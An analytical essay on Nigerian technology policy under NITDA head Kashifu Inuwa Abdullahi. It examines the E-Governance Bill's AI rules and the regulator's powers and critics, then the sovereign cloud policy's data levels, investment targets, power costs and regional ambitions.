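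In 2023 NITDA announced a similar code for AI. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) does not include an AI code among the binding and voluntary documents it identifies as in force by July 2026. It also omits the 2022 platform code, so the absence of an AI code is weak evidence that NITDA dropped the idea.

Since February 2025, federal bodies have needed NITDA's approval to buy AI-enabled IT systems worth ₦10 million or more, which already gives the agency real influence. The central bank separately requires yearly independent checks of the AI that banks use against money laundering. The 2023 data protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machine. If a lender's software alone rejected a farmer in Benue, she could already demand that a person look at her case.

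By 2025 Inuwa was talking about safeguards more often. In an interview that April, UNU-EGOV's *Know the Expert "Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi"*, he said an upcoming NITDA conference would explore how to align innovation with "ethical safeguards, equity, and public interest". He also said the E-Governance Bill would put an existing plan for digital government into law. In early 2026, when the bill was expected to pass by March, he told Bloomberg that Nigeria needed "safeguards and guardrails" to keep AI within limits and make bad actors easier to deal with, according to a version of the story on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. By August he was calling for political will, institutions and, in THISDAY's paraphrase, "appropriate legal frameworks".

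Abdullahi continued to promote AI, and in October 2026 he presented Nigeria as a destination for AI-enabled services, a step up from ordinary IT outsourcing. The title of Whitehead (2026), *Nigeria Pitches AI-Enabled Services at UNGA, While Egypt Signs the Contracts*, compares Nigeria unfavourably with Egypt. The following month, NITDA argued that local technology, investment and responsible innovation would build public trust in AI, as Alimi (2026) reported in *NITDA calls for local technology development to strengthen AI trust*. Local development may make a system easier to inspect and correct, but a locally built lending model can be as unfair as a foreign one.

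### What the E-Governance Bill would do

Chapter five of the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the rules NITDA might enforce. It applies to every "artificial intelligence agent", which in the bill means a person, company or public body that develops, sells, deploys or operates AI for use in Nigeria. (The term usually means software that acts by itself.) This includes foreign companies, as well as a Nigerian shop that adds somebody else's chatbot to its website.

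All of them would have to explain what their system does and where it fails, reduce discrimination, keep auditable records and name a contact for users. People affected by a decision must be able to contest it and obtain a remedy. These duties would vary with the system's risk and the company's means. A farmer using the farming assistant could challenge bad advice, which is part of the agency Inuwa called for, but the duties would not give her a role in designing the tool.

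NITDA would be the regulator. The table shows its main powers in the 2025 text and the limits on each.

| NITDA's power | Limit in the text |
|---|---|
| Sort AI systems into risk classes | The minister must approve |
| Add to the principles and duties by regulation | Publication in the official gazette; consultation is optional |
| Demand documents, audits and impact assessments | None specified |
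| Suspend a system | The risk must be imminent or serious |
| Order compensation, repayment of profits or a penalty | An investigation must come first; the penalty has a ceiling |
| Relax rules for companies in a supervised trial | Duties on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security still apply |

The maximum penalty is ₦10 million or 2% of the previous year's gross revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. This is proportionally heavier for firms with revenue below ₦500 million, although NITDA could always impose less. A startup with revenue of ₦150 million could pay up to ₦10 million, or 6.7% of its revenue, while a company with ₦5 billion could pay up to ₦100 million, or 2%. The chapter has no general licence for AI companies and no prison terms, which makes it considerably milder than the earlier bill to replace the NITDA Act.

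The supervised trials, or "sandboxes", are the clearest example of developmental regulation in the bill. A company could test a product for a fixed period under relaxed rules, and NITDA would have to prioritize applicants such as Nigerian startups and projects for rural communities or agriculture. The farming assistant would be a good candidate. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* adds that the trials would give regulators an early view of new technologies and their risks.

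Several press accounts describe a stricter law than the bill's 2025 text. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* and WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) reported that developers of high-risk systems, such as those in finance and surveillance, would have to submit annual impact assessments. Techpoint Africa reported that the bill names credit scoring, hiring tools and medical diagnostics as high-risk. The 2025 text leaves the risk classes to later regulations, and it requires an annual report on AI in general from the minister, not annual impact assessments from developers. NITDA could still demand yearly assessments from companies under its other powers.

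The accounts may reflect a different draft from the 2025 text, which has 58 pages and no categories of AI. In July 2026 Shuaib Salisu, chairman of the Senate's technology committee, described a 78-page bill with "about four or five" categories, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). Salisu said the Assembly had amended the bill again in 2026 to match the UN convention on cybercrime.

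He also said that the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks. The Senate had given it a second reading in July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). Tijani's forecast that it would be signed that November proved wrong, and the next target, March 2026, also passed. The Assembly also has rival AI bills to consider, including one to create a separate National AI Commission. Another would require AI developers to register and obtain licences, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users*.

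### Who would check the regulator

DigiCivic objects that the bill would let NITDA write rules, grant exemptions and enforce the law on AI without adequate oversight from parliament or anyone else. The table largely supports this objection. The minister is still the main outside check. A company in a sandbox would receive written reasons and a chance to respond before losing its place, but the section on penalties provides for no such hearing. DigiCivic also fears that a state-controlled data hub could infringe the constitutional right to privacy.

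The 2025 bill would also give NITDA a conflict of interest by making it the AI regulator. The bill's duties apply to public bodies, and NITDA both uses AI and develops it through its own centre. The agency's 2025 plan aims to get 80% of its staff working with AI tools and to halve the time it spends processing documents. If N-ATLAS gave dangerous farming advice, NITDA would have to investigate its own centre. The national strategy instead calls for an independent AI regulator, which would avoid this conflict.

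Techpoint Africa argued that the startups most exposed were those that assumed they were not AI companies. Under the bill, a lender that rents a credit-scoring model from abroad would have legal duties for a system it did not build and may be unable to inspect. The bill makes allowance for each company's technical and economic capacity, but the lender could not know how much this would help until NITDA wrote the regulations.

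Inuwa's remark about guardrails is a reasonable answer to people who want no AI law at all, but it does not address DigiCivic's complaint about the powers of the body that sets the guardrails. An independent appeals panel and compulsory consultation on new rules would meet much of that complaint without stopping NITDA from acting against bad actors.

### The risks he names

Inuwa most often warns of exclusion, wider inequality and dependence on technology that others control. In his remark about "bad actors", he did not specify whom he meant, but the term could include fraudsters and people who make deepfakes. In pushing for AI-enabled services, he treats AI as a source of jobs. He may also be responding to the threat of job losses, since routine outsourced work is among the easiest for AI to take over.

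In his 2025 interview, Abdullahi did not discuss the risk that operators could lose control of an advanced AI system and be unable to correct it or shut it down. This risk was not a main theme of his UN keynote either. Nigeria has addressed it by signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and, according to Buza and Taha, a 2024 declaration in Seoul that committed governments to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight.

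The E-Governance Bill addresses the problem only indirectly. It requires human oversight, considers a system's autonomy when assigning its risk class, and lets NITDA suspend dangerous systems. These provisions suit a bank's loan software but would be of limited use against a highly capable model trained abroad. NITDA could restrict the model's use in Nigeria but could hardly halt its training, and the 2025 text does not require such a model to pass a safety test before release.

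## His case for Nigerian control of data and computing

Nigeria has little influence over how foreign companies train their models, but more over its own records and the computers that process them. Throughout 2026, Inuwa repeatedly discussed this subject as digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the data, computing and rules its digital services depend on. In a speech described by Ibanga on NITDA's website, he also called it "digital self-determination" and said Nigeria should control its data, algorithms, AI and transactions.

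### Four kinds of control

A country can have one kind of control over data and computing without the others. Data residency is about where data is stored, so a hospital record on a disk in Lagos resides in Nigeria. Ownership is about who owns the data centre that houses the disk. Jurisdiction is about which governments can order someone to hand over the record. Control of technology means being able to run, repair and update the chips and software without a foreign supplier's consent.

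Suppose a Nigerian company owns a data centre in Lagos that stores hospital records on servers with American chips and an American company's cloud software. Jurisdiction over the records still depends on the contract with the American company. If that company only licenses the software and cannot see the records, Nigerian courts have the main authority over them. If its engineers run the system remotely, a US court could use the 2018 CLOUD Act to order the company to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The hospital could protect itself by encrypting the records and keeping the keys.

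A Nigerian owner would still not control the technology. The supplier could raise its prices or stop its updates, and the US government could restrict exports of replacement chips. The hospital might be safer using a foreign-owned data centre in Lagos if it held its own encryption keys and could move to another supplier within weeks.

### From refineries to a regional hub

Inuwa starts from the claim that data gains value when someone processes it. allAfrica's *Govt Targets 95% Digital Literacy By 2030, Says NITDA DG* (2026) reports that he called data centres "the refineries of the digital economy" in Kano in November 2026. The comparison has an obvious appeal in Nigeria, which exported crude oil and imported petrol for decades.

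Nigerian organisations spend an estimated $850 million a year on foreign cloud services, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria launches national cloud taskforce*, which gives no source for the figure. NITDA's *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026) cites a market researcher's estimate that the Nigerian cloud market was worth $1.03 billion in 2025 and will reach $3.28 billion by 2030. If both numbers are right, over four-fifths of Nigeria's cloud spending goes to foreign services.

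The comparison with oil fails because data can be in two places at once. A Lagos bank can analyse its transactions on servers in Ireland and use the results in Lagos. Moving the work to Nigeria would keep only part of the $850 million in the country, because local data centres have to import servers and pay for foreign software. Ikechukwu Nnamani, chief executive of Medallion Data Centres, expects local hosting to ease pressure on the naira, and Krishnan Ranganath of Unicloud Africa told IT Pulse that it would make services respond faster. Both run companies that would gain from the policy, although Ranganath is right about any service whose users are in Nigeria.

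Inuwa argues that Nigeria must be able to own and control its data centres because processing data is valuable. He explained in Nairobi in September that unrestricted foreign access to financial, health and intelligence records could make the country vulnerable, and that automated systems increasingly influence who gets credit or medical care, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026). The law firm Babalakin and Co, which opposed the NITDA bill, describes similar worries in *The Cloud Is Not Borderless*, citing cyberattacks and the use of digital infrastructure in conflicts between states.

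These are good reasons for control over sensitive records, but they do not establish that Nigerians must own the data centres. Tanimu Yakubu, head of the federal Budget Office, said the government need not finance or own every part of the system, and NITDA rules out building and running data centres itself. Inuwa has also welcomed foreign owners. "Come to Nigeria, work with us and build with us," he told foreign technology companies in Lagos in September, THISDAY reported. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Huawei had already joined NITDA's working group on cloud infrastructure in February 2025, alongside local operators (Aimuengheuwa, 2025, *NITDA Inaugurates National Cloud Technical Working Group*). In practice he is asking for data centres in Nigeria under Nigerian rules, which is a more achievable aim than the one he stated in Kano.

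### Whether the demand is large enough

To pay for them, Inuwa wants regulation and government purchasing to create demand that private investors can rely on. In Nairobi, he gave the example of requiring certain financial transactions to be processed domestically. In June 2026 the Central Bank of Nigeria ordered banks and payment companies to store and manage payment data in the country from 1 January 2027. Its reasons included dependence on outside infrastructure and the location of critical records, according to Nairametrics' *CBN mandates banks, fintechs to store payment data in Nigeria* (2026).

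Kasi Cloud, which is developing a data centre campus in Lagos, said the order had created demand that would encourage investment. This is the best evidence for Inuwa's argument, though the order came from the central bank, not NITDA.

The payment records take up little space. Nigeria handles over 14 billion digital payments a year, or about 440 a second on average. At two kilobytes each, a year's records would take up 28 terabytes, which fits on one large server. The larger demand comes from the systems around those records, such as fraud checks, backups and a second site that can take over if the first fails. These systems must be very reliable but may not require many new buildings.

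Adedapo Sobayo, technology chief of the financial company Rank, doubts the "processing capacity" of local data centres, Techsoma Africa reports. Kasi Cloud disagrees, saying in TechCabal's *Nigeria's data centres face major test under CBN's local hosting mandate* that "physical data centre capacity is not the problem." In its view, Nigeria lacks local alternatives to the cloud software services that banks now rent from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Both could be right, because a bank needs a dependable service as well as a building with spare space and power.

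Federal demand is harder to estimate. NITDA has promised a consolidated figure for federal IT spending but has not yet published one. Canice reports in *Nigeria Inaugurates Technical Committee on Sovereign Cloud Initiative* that, according to Inuwa, agencies submitted IT projects worth over ₦4.2 trillion for clearance between 2023 and 2026, and reviews saved more than ₦400 billion. That saving is nearly three times the one Lagos Business School reported in November. The ₦4.2 trillion covers far more than cloud services, so an investor could not use it to decide how many servers to buy.

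### Electricity and dollars

Power is the only risk in its register that NITDA rates high for both likelihood and impact. The agency expects most large data centres to need their own generation or a mixed supply. Inuwa said in Nairobi that operators could meet this need with renewable energy, gas or contracts with independent producers.

That could work, but it may be expensive. A campus with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, the size Kasi plans to reach, would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load, not counting cooling. Each extra US cent per kilowatt-hour would add nearly $9 million to its annual bill. An operator in a country with a reliable grid would need less backup power and could offer the same customers lower prices.

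Investors also buy equipment in dollars and earn much of their revenue in naira, so a fall in the naira makes their debts harder to repay. They want assurance that they can obtain dollars and take their profits out of the country. NITDA cannot give that assurance because the central bank sets foreign exchange policy. The investment strategy does not commit to any specific arrangement.

Outside observers see a large market that is hard to serve. D4D Hub's *Data Center Market Briefs Nigeria 2026* (2026) calls the country's structural challenges "immense" but says conditions are gradually improving. Even Shuaib Agaka, who praises the initiative in his allAfrica column *Nigeria's Sovereign Cloud Moment* (2026), accepts that sovereignty depends on electricity, cooling and skilled staff as well as on where servers are located.

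### What Nigeria would offer its neighbours

Inuwa wants Nigeria to become the computing hub for West and Central Africa. In Lagos he said the country was already a major internet transit hub for both regions, and that its infrastructure and skills could support landlocked neighbours. Peak traffic at Nigeria's internet exchange, where networks pass data directly to one another, doubled to two terabits per second in the year to March 2026. Nigerians using more local services could account for all of that growth, so it is weak evidence of foreign demand. Kenya and South Africa are also competing for the business, and ITWeb Africa considers South Africa's cloud industry more mature.

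His case for sovereignty also gives other countries a reason not to use the hub. If Nigeria should not leave its health records in foreign hands, Chad has the same reason not to store its own in Lagos. A treaty could reduce the problem. Estonia keeps copies of important state data in Luxembourg under an agreement that protects the servers much like an embassy. Chad could ask for similar protection and hold its own encryption keys, or take a share in the data centre.

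Inuwa spoke in Lagos and Kano about capacity in Nigeria that others could use, without common rules or joint ownership. When he discussed Africa as a whole in Kano, he mainly complained about its small share of AI training data. He also urged Kano to use the African free trade area to regain its old position as a commercial centre for the Sahel.

The ministry's cloud policy goes a little further towards common rules by providing for mutual recognition arrangements with other countries. The data protection commission is to list countries with adequate safeguards. The ministry hopes to sell services across ECOWAS, the West African bloc, but Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso left in January 2025, so Nigeria would have to negotiate with them separately.

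### How the cloud policy is meant to work

NITDA launched the National Sovereign Cloud Initiative on 4 August 2026. A sovereign cloud is a set of computing services run under national control so that a country can store and process its data at home. Along with the investment strategy, the agency issued a general guideline, a technical guideline and a framework for checking providers. On 17 August the ministry released the National Digital Cloud Policy, which replaced a 2019 policy.

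The new policy divides "sovereign data" into four levels, according to Templars' *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026). The term covers data that federal bodies generate, as well as data that others generate under federal rules if the government has specifically designated it.

| Level | Data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4, classified | National security and critical infrastructure | Storage and processing only in Nigeria; government controls the encryption keys |
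| 3, highly sensitive | Regulated personal, financial, biometric and health data | Storage in Nigeria; processing in approved environments |
| 2, sensitive | Routine administrative records | A mix of systems, with NITDA's authorisation |
| 1, open | Public information | No restriction on location |

A federal hospital's patient records could fall under level 3 and its opening hours under level 1. An online shop's customer list would normally fall outside the scheme because the policy does not require companies to keep ordinary commercial data in Nigeria. The central bank's order on payment data applies separately.

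An agency that wants to restrict data must show a governance committee that it has chosen the least restrictive way to protect the national interest. Restrictions at levels 3 and 4 also need the president's approval. The rules depend on the data, not the provider's nationality, so a foreign company can qualify to host even sensitive records. They mainly keep data in Nigeria, and only level 4 requires the government to control the encryption keys. When Templars wrote on 21 August, this whole part of the policy still awaited presidential approval.

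The levels suit the hybrid approach that Inuwa recommended in Nairobi, with sensitive work in locally controlled facilities and the rest on public clouds. Paschal Chinedu, a professor of information systems at Southern Delta University, recommends a similar approach. allAfrica's *Cloud Adoption* (2026) reports that 71% of the 124 IT and financial stakeholders in his research worried about security breaches, and only 45% used or planned to use cloud services for sensitive data. A Nigerian provider would also have to overcome that distrust, because customers would still be handing their records to another company.

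NITDA's main role in the plan is certification. It wants to certify data centres, cloud companies and the firms that help customers move their systems, and list them on a public platform. An investor can first seek an "approval in principle", which confirms that a project fits the rules and lists what remains to be done. This approval is not a licence, which NITDA has no general power to issue, and it does not guarantee government business.

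Marketing Edge reports that federal bodies must design new systems for the cloud unless NITDA grants them a published, time-limited exemption. Galaxy Backbone, the state company where Inuwa once worked, will pool their purchases. Pooling can save money because agencies that are busy at different times can share servers. For example, an examinations body needs extra computing when results come out, while a tax office needs it before a filing deadline. A dedicated fund would guarantee a minimum level of demand to encourage private investment.

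The ministry says it has separated regulation, operations and procurement to avoid conflicts of interest. However, Galaxy Backbone will both provide shared government cloud services and pool the demand for private ones, so a private provider could have to sell to federal customers mainly through a competitor. Publishing how Galaxy Backbone divides the work between itself and others would let providers check whether it treats them fairly.

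NITDA has also set up an implementation taskforce of regulators, agencies and companies to monitor progress and resolve delays. Telecompaper's *NITDA launches taskforce to drive Nigeria's sovereign cloud project* notes that the taskforce leaves the regulators' mandates unchanged, so it cannot override them. A joint committee with the Budget Office handles spending and finance. The governance committee's role is less clear, because the ministry says the minister will chair it and oversee the sovereignty rules, while NITDA describes a committee of nearly the same name as advisory, with itself as secretariat.

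### The $750 million and the capacity behind it

The policy aims to attract $250 million of private investment within 12 months and $750 million within 24, or by August 2028. The ministry's *Federal Government Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026) calls this an "initial ambition". The first target counts committed money, which investors may not yet have spent. At an assumed construction cost of $10 million per megawatt, excluding servers, $750 million would pay for about 75 megawatts, less than Kasi's planned campus alone. Kasi was already in NITDA's working group 18 months before the policy came out, so its spending could count toward the target even if the policy did little to bring it about.

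The table separates what existed when the government announced its plans from what it or private companies had promised.

| | Already in place | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | NITDA's guidelines and assurance framework; most of the cloud policy | Sovereign data rules, after presidential approval |
| Providers | Private data centres and foreign cloud services | A public list of certified providers by October 2026 |
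| Data centre capacity | No official national total; NITDA plans to establish one | About 100 megawatts at Kasi's campus when complete |
| Connectivity | Two terabits per second at the internet exchange | At least 90,000 km of additional fibre |
| Private investment | No total under the new policy | $750 million by August 2028 |

Some of the remedies may come too late for that investment. NITDA plans to work on power supply from 2026 to 2029 and to review import duties on data centre equipment from 2027 to 2029. The ministry's policy already offers duty exemptions to qualifying projects, but an investor would need to know when customs officers will apply them.

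The banks have less time, and Canice's *Nigeria Launches Taskforce to Drive Sovereign Cloud Initiative* reports that Inuwa told the taskforce to give priority to the central bank's January deadline. Techpoint Africa's *CBN data localisation push raises concerns* reports that financial companies had only about six months from the order to comply, and that their executives complained that local data centres were untested at scale. Even if the list of certified providers appeared in October as planned, a bank that waited for it would have three months at most to choose a provider, redesign its systems and copy its databases without interrupting payments. With so little time, banks may find it easiest to keep the same foreign software and run it in a Lagos data centre.
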